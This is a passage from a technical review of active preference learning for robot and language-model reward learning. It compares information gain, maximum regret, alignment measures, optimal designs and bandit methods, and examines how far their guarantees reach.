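The best theoretical support comes from a different field. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, study the kind of survey that market researchers use to find out which product features people care about. As in reward learning, a person has unknown linear weights and picks a favourite from a few options. The difference is in how errors arise:

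- The weights and the options fully determine which option is the person's true favourite.
- The recorded answer depends on the weights and on earlier answers only through that true favourite.
- Different true favourites lead to different probabilities of the recorded answers.

The true favourite must pass through a fixed noise channel, so someone who gives the wrong answer 15 per cent of the time does so whether the options are nearly tied or far apart. The prior over the weights must also be continuous.

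Under these assumptions, the information gain of a question depends only on how it divides the belief among the possible true favourites. It has a maximum C, called the capacity of the channel, which is the same whatever the person has answered so far. Since the total information is the sum of the expected gains from each question, no plan can beat

information from K questions ≤ K × C

If a person comparing two options makes errors at the same rate e whichever option is better, each answer gives at most C = 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. An error rate of 15 per cent gives C = 0.39, so ten questions yield at most 3.9 bits.

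Greedy selection doesn't need adaptive submodularity to be optimal if the robot can always construct a question that divides the belief in the ideal proportions. It then gains C from every question and reaches the bound exactly, so planning ahead could not improve on it. Greedy selection went wrong in the eight-candidate problem because its first choice left only lopsided questions. When the robot can build questions freely, another ideal question is always available, so an early choice can't spoil later ones.

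Pallone and colleagues require the set of options to have a non-empty interior, so that the difference between two options can point in any direction in feature space. If errors are equally likely in all directions, the ideal question makes every option equally likely to be the true favourite, and such a question always exists.

The bound is harder to reach when errors are lopsided. Suppose that a person who prefers the left option always says so, but a person who prefers the right option says "left" half the time. The ideal question would have a 60 per cent chance that the left option is the true favourite, and would gain 0.322 bits. But if the belief is symmetric around zero, every question splits it 50–50 and gains 0.311 bits. In general, let δ be the smallest share of the belief that a plane through the origin can cut off. With two options, the robot can reach the bound on a given question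 exactly when the largest share the ideal question gives to either option is at most 1 − δ. With three or more options, the robot can reach the bound if the largest share is strictly below 1 − δ, and cannot if it is above.

Pallone and colleagues show that when the robot can't achieve the ideal split, it can still gain information at a steady rate, within a constant factor of the bound. The shortfall per question is at most a constant times the square of the amount by which the ideal share exceeds 1 − δ. (Their printed formula uses the smaller of two constants, but the argument only holds with the larger.) This result is weaker because it doesn't show that greedy selection is the best plan in such cases.

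With a fixed list of options, the robot may have to ask lopsided questions, but the bound is still useful. At the 15 per cent error rate, a 60–40 split gains 0.376 bits, compared with 0.390 for an even split. A robot that always finds a split at least as even as 60–40 therefore gains at least 96 per cent of the information that any plan could. This is much stronger than the 63 per cent guarantee, and the robot can check it as it goes along.

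The theorem assumes a fixed noise channel. With equal error rates, the person's uncertainty is the same for every question with a true favourite, so subtracting it doesn't change how the questions rank. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is then exactly as good as a choice between 2 and 8. Volume removal would pick the same two-way questions as information gain, because both look for the most even split. The theorem therefore supports greedy information gain only where the main reason for preferring it to volume removal no longer applies.

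Under the Boltzmann model the steady rate can't last either, at least when the features have a limited range. As the robot's belief approaches the true weights, any question that still splits that belief evenly must offer two options that all the remaining candidates rate almost equally. If two equally likely candidates prefer opposite options by one unit of reward each, the answer gives 0.16 bits at β = 1. Halving both margins reduces this to 0.04 bits.

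### Bits and correct predictions

Even in their own setting, Pallone and colleagues worried that entropy is not an intuitive measure of success. They also considered misclassification error, the probability of wrongly predicting which option the person would prefer in a randomly drawn question. Minimising this error over a series of questions is intractable, so they used the knowledge gradient, a one-step rule that picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the error most.

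They compared the two rules on simulated readers choosing between physics papers, with 13,108 papers from 2014 as the options. At each step both rules chose from 15 randomly drawn papers. In the main test, readers gave their true favourite 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random. Each rule did better on its own measure, but the differences over 100 runs were small. They stayed small when the noise and the prior were varied.

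However, the one-step rule needs much more computation, because it has to score every possible question against every possible test question. For pairs from 15 papers, that means 11,025 combinations, compared with 105 for the entropy rule. With the same amount of work, the entropy rule could search pairs from 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues therefore recommend entropy, and expect it would outperform the one-step rule if both were given the same amount of computation.

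There is little theory connecting information gain to misclassification error. The proven lower bound on misclassification error depends on the information gained, but it is never above zero for test questions with two options, the only kind used in the experiments. Both rules are also greedy, so their agreement doesn't show that either is close to the best plan for reducing errors.

The measures differed most on how many options to show. By entropy, three options always look better than two, because a three-way answer can carry more bits. But when answers were very noisy or the prior was informative, two-way questions reduced misclassification faster. With high noise, the system learned nothing about the reader's preferences from three-way questions. Real people may also make more errors as the number of options grows, which a fixed noise model does not capture. Pallone and colleagues advise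 against using entropy to choose the number of options.

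## The view that the goal or the guarantee should be replaced

Some researchers argue that information about the reward weights is the wrong thing to maximise, because people judge a robot by what it does, and many different weights can lead it to do the same thing. Others would rather know how many answers it takes to make the learned preferences accurate than how greedy selection compares with the best plan.

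### Asking about routes instead of weights

Suppose the tray-carrying robot has four possible routes. Each unit of travel time adds 1 to a route's penalty and each unit of crowding adds v, where v is equally likely to be 0.5, 2, 3 or 4. The person wants the route with the lowest total penalty and answers without error.

| Route | Time | Crowding | Cost if v = 0.5 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
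| Short | 10 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 34 | 42 |
| Detour | 16 | 2 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Loop A | 20 | 6 | 23 | 32 | 38 | 44 |
| Loop B | 30 | 2 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 38 |

The short route is best if v = 0.5 and the detour is best otherwise, so the robot can learn which route to take by asking the person to choose between them. But the answer splits the candidates one to three and gives only 0.81 bits of information. Asking the person to choose between Loop A and Loop B splits the candidates evenly and gives a full bit, although nobody would want either loop. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about the loops, and half the time it still doesn't know which route to take.

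Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, propose choosing questions by how costly a mistake would be. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of candidate weights at random and compute the best route for each.
2. Take two candidates, w and w′, with best routes P and Q. Divide the cost of P to someone with weights w′ by the cost of Q to that person. This ratio is the regret of choosing P when w′ is true. Compute the regret of choosing Q when w is true in the same way.
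3. Add the two regrets and multiply the sum by the current probabilities of w and w′.
4. Show the person the two routes from the pair with the highest score.
5. Multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.85, and of every other candidate by 0.15.
6. After the last question, average the weights by probability and take the best route for that average.

In the example, the pair of candidates v = 0.5 and v = 4 has the highest score, with regrets of 17/14 and 42/24. The robot therefore asks the person to choose between the short route and the detour. If the person picks the detour, three candidates are left, but the robot should do the same thing under all three.

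Much like volume removal, the score as printed can favor showing the person two identical routes. Each regret is a ratio that equals 1 when a route is compared with itself, so the pair scores 2 instead of 0 before the multiplication by probabilities. After the person picks the detour, pairing v = 4 with itself scores 0.20 and pairing it with v = 0.5 scores 0.05, so the robot would show two copies of the detour. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this. The version that Wilde and colleagues used for driving, which has rewards instead of costs, already gives identical routes a score of zero.

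Step 5 assumes that people make errors at the same rate on every question. Under that assumption, selecting questions by information gain gives no reason to avoid near-ties, but selecting them by maximum regret still does, because it favors routes that differ a lot in cost.

### How maximum regret performed

Wilde and colleagues compared their method with information gain on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model. Each person answered 10 questions, and there were 200 runs per task.

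- On the driving task with four features, the two methods produced equally good drives, even though information gain had learned the weights more accurately.
- With a longer list of driving features, information gain stopped improving after about six questions. Its median drive was still about 5 per cent worse than the best one after ten questions, while maximum regret was close to zero after eight.
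- In the third task, a mobile robot had to learn which of 18 marked areas to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the right route in nearly every run after five questions. After eight, information gain still had an average error of about 15 per cent.

In the two driving tasks, questions chosen by maximum regret were also easier to answer than those chosen by information gain. The simulated people had a 94 per cent chance of answering correctly in one task and 96 per cent in the other, compared with 84 and 92 per cent for information gain questions. In the mobile task, the chance was 99 per cent for both methods.

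The mobile result is impressive, but the test rather favours the method. Each start and goal had only 5 to 32 precomputed routes, and five error-free answers can in principle pick out one item from 32. The method has also not yet been tested with real people, which Wilde and colleagues list as future work. They don't prove any bound, and they describe the rule as a greedy heuristic for reducing the largest possible error.

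Bits wasted on one task may also be useful on the next. If the robot moves to a building where the best route depends on whether v is above or below 2.5, the question about the loops would have been the better one. Wilde and colleagues tested learned weights in new scenarios. For driving, the error of a drive in the training scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in new scenarios, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. With the longer feature list, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted the error in new scenarios, because learning about the areas along one route gave little information about the areas along another.

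### A measure chosen by the designer

Maximum regret also requires a planner that can find the best behaviour for any weights, which is often the hardest part of the problem. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by letting the designer define what makes two reward functions alike. Bıyık, who led the work on information gain, is a co-author.

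The designer supplies an alignment measure f(w, w′), which is high when w and w′ agree on whatever matters for the task. The true weights are unknown, so the robot can't compute how well its belief aligns with them. It instead measures how well the belief aligns with itself, by drawing two candidates from it at random and averaging f. The best question is the one expected to make this average highest after the answer:

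score of a question = Σ E[P(q | w) × P(q | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and the averages are over independent draws of w and w′ from the belief before the answer. Using this belief makes the method practical, because the robot can draw one sample of weights and score every question with it instead of drawing a new sample for each answer it might get.

For the four routes, a simple measure would be f = 1 if two candidates have the same best route and 0 otherwise. The question about the short route and the detour then scores 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, because after either answer all the remaining candidates have the same best route. The question about the loops scores 0.75, so the robot asks the same question as under maximum regret.

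Ellis and colleagues use three more elaborate measures:

- *Log-likelihood* takes a list of test questions and finds the option that w′ favours in each. It adds up the log-probabilities of those choices under w, then repeats the calculation with w and w′ swapped.
- *EPIC* is an existing distance between reward functions that ignores certain differences known to leave the best behaviour unchanged. The alignment is minus the distance.
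- *ρ-projection* turns each reward function into a list of Boltzmann choice probabilities over a fixed set of trajectories. The alignment is minus the distance between the two lists.

Information gain is a special case where f is the log-probability of w after the answer, although f then depends on the belief as well as the two candidates.

Ellis and colleagues also state that Golovin and Krause's fixed-budget guarantee for greedy selection applies if the average alignment is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. But they acknowledge that the measures people commonly use for choosing questions in reward learning are not adaptive submodular, and they don't show that any of their own three measures is.

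The simple measure above doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that a question's expected gain never rise as questions are answered. In the earlier problem with eight equally likely candidates, suppose each has a different best route. The chance that two draws agree on the best route is 1/8 at first. Each single-feature question doubles it, to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1, for gains of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The gain from each remaining question therefore doubles with every answer. Greedy selection can still do well here, as it can with information gain, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

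All three experiments used simulated people and tested whether preferences learned in one setting carried over to another. A synthetic task had 15 features, ten of which followed a different distribution in the target setting. In a feeding task, the robot had to learn where to hold a spoon by asking about one model of arm, then apply this to another. In a text task, the learner used comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions to learn about writing quality, then applied the result to a philosophy forum. The new methods beat information gain on every measure of alignment in each task, by up to 85 per cent.

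It is hard to tell how much of this came from having a better goal. Unlike information gain, the new methods could use examples from the target setting when choosing questions. In the text task, choosing questions by log-likelihood also led to better final ρ-projection scores than choosing them by ρ-projection itself. Ellis and colleagues suggest greedy selection as one possible reason, since ρ-projection had been ahead after fewer questions.

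### How much an answer tells about the weights

The other proposal comes from statistics, where optimal design means deciding how often to take each measurement so that the error of an estimate is as small as possible. Write x = Φ(A) − Φ(B) for the difference in features between two options, and μ for the probability that the person picks A under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The Fisher information matrix adds up what all the answers reveal about w:

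H = Σ μ(1 − μ) x xᵀ

Here x xᵀ is the square table of pairwise products of the entries of x. The factor μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 for an exact tie and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. If the robot fits w to the answers by maximum likelihood, the variance of its estimate of x·w is roughly xᵀH⁻¹x, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of H, which minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance xᵀH⁻¹x among all the questions.

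In an example with two features, speed and distance from people, the true weights are 2 and 0.5. One question compares routes that differ by one unit of speed, and the other compares routes that differ by one unit of distance. The person picks the faster route 88 per cent of the time and the route farther from people 62 per cent of the time, so an answer carries information of 0.105 for the speed question and 0.235 for the distance question. The determinant of the information matrix is largest when the robot asks each question half the time. A G-optimal design here makes the variances of the two weight estimates equal, which requires asking about speed 69 per cent of the time because each answer about speed carries less information.

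Many designs leave out the factor μ(1 − μ), as if people gave numerical scores instead of choosing. The two criteria then always agree, by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, and the largest variance multiplied by the number of answers is exactly d, the number of features. An advantage of these designs is that the robot can compute them without an estimate of w. But *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that they are not guaranteed to be optimal for choices. Its method keeps the factor and also selects which person to ask.

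### Error bounds from a fixed design

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to questions with several options. Before collecting any answers, its method computes how often to ask each question, and it never revises the plan. When people score every option, the largest squared prediction error after n questions is of order d²/n, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's bound on the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially with n, but more slowly when two options are close.

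Choosing questions at random can't match this in general. Suppose only one question in 1,000 reveals anything about tray height. Random selection would pick it once every 1,000 turns on average, while an optimal design for three features would pick it far more often. Mukherjee and colleagues show that in such cases the error bound for random questions grows with the length of the list instead of the number of features.

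*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also selects questions greedily, building a batch by repeatedly adding the question that most increases the logarithm of the determinant. This logarithm is submodular, and the robot picks the whole batch before it sees the answers, so the 1978 theorem for fixed lists gives the 63 per cent guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it applies to a logarithm. If the best batch would shrink the volume of the ellipsoid a thousandfold, the greedy batch is guaranteed to shrink it only 79-fold.

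### Which preferences are still in doubt

D- and G-optimal designs aim to estimate everything well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong aim if the system only needs to know which option the person prefers in each pair. Suppose the estimate of x·w for one question lies between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.3. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preference is already clear. The second includes zero, so the preference is still uncertain, but a criterion based only on width would favor asking the first question.

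Their interval comes from earlier work on logistic models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimate of x·w is at most

2.4 × √(xᵀH⁻¹x) × √(log(2(2 + m)/δ))

where m is the number of distinct questions asked. A preference is settled once this half-width is smaller than the estimated margin |x·w|. The half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so a margin half as large takes about four times as many answers.

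Zhao and Jun therefore choose how often to ask each question by minimising the largest value of

√(xᵀH⁻¹x) / |x·w|

The denominator is what G-optimal design leaves out. In the two-feature example, the answers needed to make each half-width smaller than the true margin, with δ = 0.05, are roughly:

| Design | Share of speed questions | Share of distance questions | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
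| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| G-optimal | 69% | 31% | 1,600 |
| Zhao and Jun | 12% | 88% | 570 |

This rule asks most of its questions about the near-tie, which maximum regret would avoid. Whether near-ties are worth asking about depends heavily on how people make errors. The goals also differ, since maximum regret is meant to find the single best behaviour, whereas Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order. They argue that a reward model used to train a language model has to tell the second-best response from the third-best, not just identify the best.

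The robot can't compute the ideal shares without knowing w, so the full algorithm approaches them in rounds. It first asks a set of G-optimal warm-up questions to get a rough estimate. In each round, it picks the shares that best narrow the intervals of the unsettled questions, asks accordingly, and drops every question whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold that halves each round. When no unsettled questions remain, the algorithm repeats all the questions from those rounds and fits the final weights to the new answers, because the interval is valid only if the answers used in the fit did not influence which questions were asked.

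### The label bound and the lower bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of answers this takes is at most, ignoring constants, logarithms and a rounding term,

ρ\* + ρ₀ + d²/κ₀

The leading term ρ\* measures how hard the particular problem is. It is the smallest achievable value of the largest xᵀH⁻¹x/(x·w)², with H averaged per answer, and equals 19.4 in the two-feature example. The term ρ₀ covers the answers needed before the interval is valid, and d²/κ₀ covers the warm-up, where κ₀ is the smallest value of μ(1 − μ) over all questions.

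The extra terms can easily be larger than ρ\*. The interval holds only once xᵀH⁻¹x is below a fixed limit, about 1/510 in the two-feature example. Reaching that limit takes about 7,000 answers, most of them about speed, whereas 570 would settle both preferences if the interval were valid from the start. For a closer call, ρ\* would dominate. If the weight on distance were 0.05 instead of 0.5, settling that preference would take about 47,000 answers.

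Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. Consider any strategy, however cleverly it adapts, that gets every preference right with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the true weights are (apart from exact ties). The average number of answers that it needs is at least

8 κ_B × ρ\* × log(1/(2.4δ))

where κ_B is the value of μ(1 − μ) at the largest margin B in the problem. In the example, this comes to about 35 answers. The leading term of the upper bound therefore has the right form, up to a factor of 1/(8κ_B), as well as constants and logarithms. That factor is 1.2 for B = 2 but 19 for B = 5 and about 2,750 for B = 10, so the result says little when some choices are very one-sided.

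This recovers some of what adaptive submodularity was supposed to provide, because it compares a practical method with every possible adaptive strategy. But these strategies have to be reliable for every w, whereas Golovin and Krause's best plan only has to do well on average over the prior.

### The greedy rule and real preference data

Solving for the best shares in every round is cumbersome, so Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule. It asks the question whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero, measured as the half-width minus the estimated margin.

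The rule has no general guarantee. The analysis covers one family of problems, where each of d questions reveals a single weight and all the weights are 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε² answers, while a greedy G-optimal rule needs d/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 against 10,000. Even here, the proof uses the interval for questions chosen in advance, although the rule chooses them based on earlier answers. This gap in the proof looks repairable for this family because the estimate of each weight depends only on the answers to its own question, but most preference problems lack this property.

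Zhao and Jun tested this greedy rule on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, which records people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. A frozen language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features, and the system learned only a linear reward on those features, from batches of 50 comparisons. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then levelled off, while choosing pairs with the smallest estimated margin started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy rule combines these two criteria, which probably explains why it did well throughout.

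In a further test, each learned reward model picked the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks, and on average the greedy rule did better than every alternative. Its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

The algorithm with the guarantee was tested only in a simulation with 100 comparisons and 15 features, and in a modified form that reuses all its answers. It settled more preferences than any alternative, but the reported budgets were 10,048 and 20,000 answers, or at least 100 per comparison. No human annotator would tolerate that much repetition, and one person's repeated answers to the same question are not independent.

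### Language models and bandits

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic rule, that people answer at most once per prompt. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. In place of a reward, it uses how much more likely a response has become than under the original model. Kveton and colleagues treat everything below the network's last layer as fixed, which turns the problem into a logistic model with known features and lets them choose prompts greedily by D-optimal design. One version of their method collects new answers as it goes, and another selects from answers people have already given.

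They prove that the error in the predicted log-odds is of order d/√n after n answers, up to logarithms. They can't repeat an informative question, so they have to assume that the prompts and responses are diverse enough to keep supplying new information. *ActiveDPO* (2025) makes the broader criticism that earlier methods with guarantees either assume a linear reward or don't use the language model itself to choose the data. Treating the lower layers as fixed only partly answers this criticism, because ordinary training changes those layers and therefore the features.

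Bandit theory offers a guarantee about both the system's behaviour and the number of questions it asks. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that faces a new situation in each of T rounds, picks two actions, and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. The system keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far reasonably well. If the same action is best under all of them, it takes that action and asks nothing. Otherwise, it asks the expert to compare two of the actions that could still be best.

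Over T rounds, the total shortfall of Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm from the best actions is at most of order √T or d/Δ, and the number of questions it asks is at most of order T or d²/Δ², whichever is smaller in each case. d measures the complexity of the set of possible preference functions, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. The system can stop asking after a while if Δ is large, but the bound allows a question in every round if Δ is tiny. The algorithm doesn't require knowing Δ in advance or assuming that the reward is linear.

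All of these guarantees rest on assumptions about the reward and the person:

| Source | What the guarantee limits | Assumed about the reward | Assumed about the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellis and colleagues | Shortfall from the best plan, if the measure is adaptive submodular | Some candidate predicts nearly the same answers as the true reward | A known choice model; answers independent given the reward |
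| Mukherjee and colleagues | Prediction error and wrongly ordered pairs | Linear in known features | Scores with independent errors, or rankings from an extended Boltzmann model |
| Zhao and Jun | Answers needed to get every pair right | Linear in known features, no exact ties, a known lower limit on μ(1 − μ) | Boltzmann choices, independent even when a question is repeated |
| Kveton and colleagues | Error in predicted log-odds | Linear in the last layer's features | Boltzmann choices, one answer per prompt |
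| Sekhari and colleagues | Shortfall in behaviour and number of questions | Belongs to a known set of functions | Consistent preferences and a known formula linking them to choices |

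## Infinitely many reward functions and infinitely many questions

The guarantee on the number of questions compares how many greedy selection and the best plan need to narrow a list of candidates down to one. With real-valued reward weights, there are infinitely many candidates, and neither method can narrow them to one with a finite number of questions. Twenty two-way answers, for example, can sort the candidates into at most 2²⁰ groups, and at least one group must still have infinitely many members. Each exact w also has prior probability zero, so ln(1/p_min) is infinite and the theorem's bound places no limit on how many questions greedy selection needs.

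The fixed-budget guarantee doesn't involve p_min, which is why Sadigh could apply it to continuous weights. But it assumes that the robot finds the best question, or one nearly as good, and a robot that moves continuously has infinitely many questions to search.

### Putting the weights on a grid

The usual fix is to round the weights. Suppose there are five features, each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the robot considers only multiples of 0.1. Each weight then has 21 possible values, so there are at most 21⁵ = 4,084,101 candidates. The unit ball fills about a sixth of this cube, but restricting the candidates to the ball lowers the natural logarithm of their number only from 15.2 to 13.2.

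Error-free answers cannot distinguish all the points on this grid, because w and 2w rank all options the same way. The robot therefore has to keep only one candidate per direction, which leaves about 3.9 million candidates and hardly changes the logarithm.

For equal priors and two-way questions, the smallest simple factor that Zhuo and Nagarajan report is ln m, or about 15 here. The original formula, ln m + 1, gives about 16. If every question could halve the list, 22 questions would be enough, but the ln m bound would still hold if greedy selection took 334. The factors in the more general theorems are much larger: 65 in the bound from Al-Thani and colleagues and 263 in the corrected version of Golovin and Krause.

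| Features | Spacing | Candidates | Questions if each halves the list | Factor ln m | Questions the bound allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.1 million | 22 | 15 | 334 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 38 | 27 | 1,014 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 30 | 1,337 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 77 | 53 | 4,057 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 88 | 61 | 5,349 |

Each additional decimal place adds about 2.3 per feature to the factor. Doubling the number of features doubles the factor and quadruples the number of questions the bound allows.

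Better proofs can improve the guarantee only to a limited extent. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) proved in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* that, with equal priors, greedy selection stays within a factor of 6 log m / log C of the best plan, where C is the average number of questions the best plan needs. On the five-feature grid with C = 22, this factor is 30, which is worse than ln m. It is better than ln m only when C is above about 400. They also constructed lists of questions on which greedy selection falls behind by a factor of this form, up to a constant. So the factor can grow without limit as the list of candidates grows, at least for contrived questions. A robot that can always find a question that halves the list of candidates doesn't have this problem, but the theorem doesn't use that fact.

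Unequal priors weaken the guarantee further, because p_min is then the probability of the least likely point on the grid. Golovin and Krause suggest running greedy selection on an altered prior in which no candidate has a probability much below 1/m². This raises the best plan's average number of questions by at most one and keeps ln(1/p_min) to about 2 ln m, or 30 on the five-feature grid. Zhuo and Nagarajan point out that a proof based on adaptive submodularity can't be expected to do better than ln(1/p_min), so they analyse their counting rule differently.

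The person's true weights are also almost never on the grid, and no choice of factor can fix the problem this causes. Two error-free answers can confine the weights to a thin wedge that misses all the neighbouring grid points but contains a distant one. The robot would then settle on the distant point even though it followed the procedure correctly.

### Weights that give the same answers

A finite set of trajectories offers a more natural way to divide the weights. In the earlier example with four routes, a person prefers the route with the lower total of travel time plus v times crowding. If v can now be any number from 0 to 5, the short route and the detour tie at v = 1, the two loops at v = 2.5, and the short route and Loop B at v = 3.33. No other pair changes order within the range. These three values divide the range into four intervals, and any two people in the same interval would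 give the same error-free answers to all six possible questions.

The robot loses nothing by treating each interval as a single candidate, so the identification guarantee applies with m = 4 and no rounding. In general, each question cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary, and the boundaries divide it into finitely many regions.

There can be a great many regions. Ten trajectories with five features can produce up to 128,288. A list of 500,000 questions, the length Bıyık and colleagues used in their 2019 experiments, can produce about 5 × 10²¹, for which ln m is 50. This is worse than the grid with a spacing of 0.01. Some regions can also be extremely thin, so adding one trajectory can sharply reduce p_min. If the robot can choose from a continuum of trajectories, the number of regions is infinite again.

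### Weights with the same best path

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) merge the weights further in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. They consider a robot in an industrial building where a user has marked roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. Each unknown weight is the amount of time the user would give up to respect one of these constraints. Two sets of weights are equivalent if they have the same best path, even if they would give different answers about other paths. In the example, the four intervals become two regions, one where the short route is best (v below 1) and one where the detour is best (v above 1).

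The robot keeps a probability for each region. When the user picks one path over another, it multiplies the probability of each region by one of three factors:

- p, the user's assumed accuracy, if all the weights in the region agree with the choice;
- 1 − p, if they all disagree;
- 1/2, if the comparison cuts through the region.

Greedy selection then works as in volume removal, with the summed probabilities of the regions in place of volume.

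Wilde and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with 26, 41 or 52 constraints. With 52 constraints, a grid with 21 values per weight would have nearly 10⁶⁹ points. Within 30 questions the method settled on the right region in 70 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for volume removal, even though the simulated users answered according to the model that volume removal assumes. When users made errors at a constant rate of 20 per cent, the figures were 42 and 20 per cent. Wilde and colleagues' explanation is that regions vary enormously in size, so a robot can remove a lot of volume without learning much about which path is best. To make the comparison fair, they had both methods choose from the same sampled paths, so these results don't show how volume removal would perform with a full continuous search.

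The formal case for the method is weaker. Counting the regions is #P-hard, which makes a fast exact method very unlikely, so the robot works with a random sample of weights. A sample of 1,000 misses a region that fills a thousandth of the space 37 per cent of the time, and the robot can't select a region that the sample missed.

Wilde and colleagues also say that greedy selection achieves 1 − 1/e of the optimum if the robot can choose both paths in each question. Their appendix only sketches an argument, that the remaining probability puts a shrinking limit on each question's gain. That doesn't prove the claim, since a gain can rise while staying below a falling limit. But the claim is correct within their model. For every region, the factors for the two possible answers add up to 1, so Sadigh's argument about volume still works with a sum instead of an integral.

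However, in their experiments one of the two paths is always the user's current favourite. The proof only works if the robot's next question is at least as good as any question in the best plan, but that plan might compare two paths, neither of which is the current favourite. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version they tested. For that version, they prove that the robot eventually finds the right region, but not how fast.

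The guarantee also shares a known weakness of volume removal. A comparison that cuts through every region gets the highest possible score, even though the robot learns nothing from it.

### Why the regions leak

The factor of 1/2 can also give the wrong probability for two answers together. Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere in the detour region, from 1 to 5. An error-free person there prefers Loop B to both Loop A and the short route exactly when v is above 3.33, which has probability 0.42. The method multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 and gets 0.25. Bayes' rule allows this multiplication only if the answers are independent once the region is known, but here both depend on where in the region v lies.

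Grouping the weights by the answers they imply, rather than by their best path, solves this for people who make no errors, but not for Boltzmann choosers. With β = 0.1, the probability of choosing the detour over the short route rises from 0.50 at v = 1 to 0.71 at v = 2.5, within a single interval. No finite grouping makes the choice probabilities constant within every group.

The robot could use smaller pieces and tolerate small differences within each, but the errors multiply. Suppose the list has only 20 questions, and within each piece the assumed probability of every answer is within a factor of 1.05 of the truth. Across all 20 answers, the error could reach a factor of 2.65 in either direction. Golovin and Krause's rule for inaccurate beliefs then gives α = 7, which lowers the fixed-budget guarantee from 63 to 13 per cent. Errors in different directions would often cancel, but the guarantee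 has to hold even when they don't.

### Searching for a good enough question

A weaker fixed-budget guarantee still holds if the search finds only 1/α of the best available gain. With equal budgets, the guarantee falls to 1 − exp(−1/α), which is 55 per cent if the search always gets 80 per cent of the best gain, 39 per cent if it gets half, and 10 per cent if it gets a tenth. Asking α times as many questions restores the guarantee to 63 per cent.

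An occasional bad question does little harm. In the proof, a question that achieves a share s of the best gain closes at least s/k of the remaining gap, so the guarantee depends on the sum of the shares. Nine perfect searches and one useless one still guarantee 59 per cent of the optimum. But the robot has to know a lower limit on these shares, and the usual search methods don't provide one.

When Bıyık and colleagues construct questions from scratch, they search over the starting situation and two sequences of actions using a quasi-Newton method, which starts with a guess and keeps improving it until no small change helps. The problem isn't convex, so the search may stop at a mediocre question when much better ones exist elsewhere. To calculate α, the robot would need to know the gain of the best question, which the search may not have found. It is encouraging if ten searches from different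 starting points all end with the same gain, but an eleventh could still find a better question.

### Choosing from a pool

Many systems instead generate a pool of trajectories in advance and score every question. Then α = 1, apart from estimation error, but the theorem compares greedy selection only with plans that use the same pool. If no two trajectories in the pool differ in tray height, greedy selection may do as well as any of those plans and still never reveal whether the person wants the tray high or low.

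A random pool is less restrictive than this suggests when there are few features. Suppose there are five features, the differences between options point in random directions, and the robot already knows the direction of w to within one degree. About 2.6 per cent of questions can still narrow it down further, or about 26 in a pool of 1,000 and 13,000 in a pool of 500,000. This fits Sadigh's finding that constructing new questions had no advantage over a fixed sample when any combination of five feature differences was possible.

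Real trajectories tend to be more alike. They may differ in only a few directions, and the differences may be small, which makes the answers less reliable under the Boltzmann model. A larger pool helps with both problems and can never make the best plan worse, but it can make greedy selection choose a worse one, as the all-three-features question did.

Golovin and Krause give a bound that the robot can compute as it asks questions. If f is adaptive submodular, the best plan for the next k questions can't gain more than the sum of the k largest gains currently available. For volume removal, this bound is useless early on, since two questions that each remove half the remaining volume add up to all of it. But if the best question in the pool would remove only 1 per cent of the remaining volume, no plan could remove more than 10 per cent with ten questions. It may then make sense to stop or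 get a better pool.

### Estimating the gains

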